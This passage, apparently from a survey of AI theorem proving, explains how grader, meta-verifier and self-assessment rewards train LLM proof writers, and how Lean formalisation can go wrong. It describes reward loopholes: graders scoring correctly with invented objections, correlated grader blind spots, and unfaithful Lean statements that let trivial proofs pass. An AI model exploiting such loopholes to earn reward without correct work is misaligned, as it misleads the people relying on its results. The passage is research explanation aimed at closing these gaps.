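A grader can earn this reward in full even when its objections are wrong. Suppose experts gave the faulty odd-number proof a 0. A grader that also gives it a 0 gets the full reward, even if it objects to S3, which is true, and misses the error in S2. This matters because the proof writer will later use the grader's objections to revise its work.

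Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the problems an analysis reports are real and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training labels by scoring analyses. The first grader's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing an error lowers the reward even when the verdict is right. The average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the improvement may be partly an artefact, because quality was measured by the same meta-verifier whose scores the first grader had been trained to raise.

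The grader then serves as the reward model for a proof writer, which has to submit a proof together with an assessment of it. Apart from a formatting check, the reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-assessment),

where s is now the grader's score for the proof and s′ is the writer's own. If the self-assessment is otherwise flawless, the rewards are as follows.

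| Grader's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims the grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The writer gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it. But admitting a fault only raises the reward if the grader would also find that fault.

As the writer improves, its errors get harder to spot, so the grader needs new labels. Shao and colleagues generate several analyses of each new proof and have the meta-verifier check every reported problem. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem holds up, it gets 1. Otherwise they discard the proof or send it to a mathematician. An error confirmed this way lowers the proof's score however many analyses praised it, so the rule respects joint correctness, unlike an average. In the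 last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

Using a large search in which it wrote, graded and revised many proofs, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the model's own grading.

In that search, a proof counted as finished when it passed all 64 checks by the grader. If each check independently missed an error 90% of the time, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But the checks all come from one model, so an error that the model never detects will pass all 64, a weakness that Lean does not have.

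The reward is still a single number for the whole proof. The list of errors could in principle be used to assign blame to S2, but the writer instead receives it as text for its next draft. Leanabell-Prover-V2 used Lean's messages in the same way.

### Combining graders with Lean

Later systems use informal proofs as plans for formal ones. In Seed-Prover 1.5, one model writes a proof in ordinary language. A second model turns that proof into a *sketch*, a Lean file in which the main theorem follows from several lemmas that don't have proofs yet. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If the prover can do neither, the system divides the lemma further, and if the prover disproves a lemma, the system revises the sketch.

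The sketch model's reward combines both kinds of feedback. It is 1 only if the sketch has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure and a language-model judge scores it at least 0.7. Otherwise it is −1. If the informal prover finds that any lemma is false, the judge's part counts as −1 and the whole sketch fails. A sum of lemma scores would let several good lemmas make up for a false one, even though a proof that relies on a false lemma is invalid.

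This arrangement also makes the grader's mistakes less serious. If the grader approves a false lemma, the prover wastes time trying to prove it, but Lean won't accept a final proof that relies on it. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a similar mistake could reward a wrong proof. However, the problem first has to be translated into Lean.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a translator renders the odd-number theorem as the reasonable-looking "there is an integer m equal to (n² − 1)/8". Lean's integer division rounds down, so such an m exists for every n, odd or even. A one-line proof therefore passes without establishing the original claim.

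*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says kernel-checked proofs completely eliminate "hallucinations". That is fair for the proofs, but not for a language model's translations of problems into Lean. According to the same lectures, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from about a million problems translated this way. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives an example in which an unfaithful statement lets two different answers to the same problem pass.

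People make these errors too. The Seed-Prover 1.5 team found significant problems in the statements of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, and removed several faulty versions of Paul Erdős's open problems. The LongCat team found official benchmark statements that didn't match the original problems and replaced them with its own model's translations.

Only a learned model can automatically check whether a translation keeps the original problem's meaning, because the original is in ordinary language. LongCat-Flash-Prover uses a language model to discard translations that don't match their source. With tool feedback and eight tries per problem, the system produced an acceptable translation for 97% to 100% of problems on seven benchmarks. But acceptability was measured with the same kind of check that had filtered the training data, so misreadings that this check tends to overlook would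 not lower the score.

A wrong translation is often harmless in training, because a prover can still learn from a valid proof of an unintended theorem. But a false statement has no proof, so trying to prove it wastes computation, and a prover learns little from a trivial one. Errors matter much more when someone wants to rely on the result, so benchmark builders still use people to check statements. Epoch AI notes that experts have vetted the Lean version of each theorem in ProofBench, a test by the company Vals AI, and Lean's own public leaderboard adds new problems only after a review. Solutions don't need this review because a program can check them.
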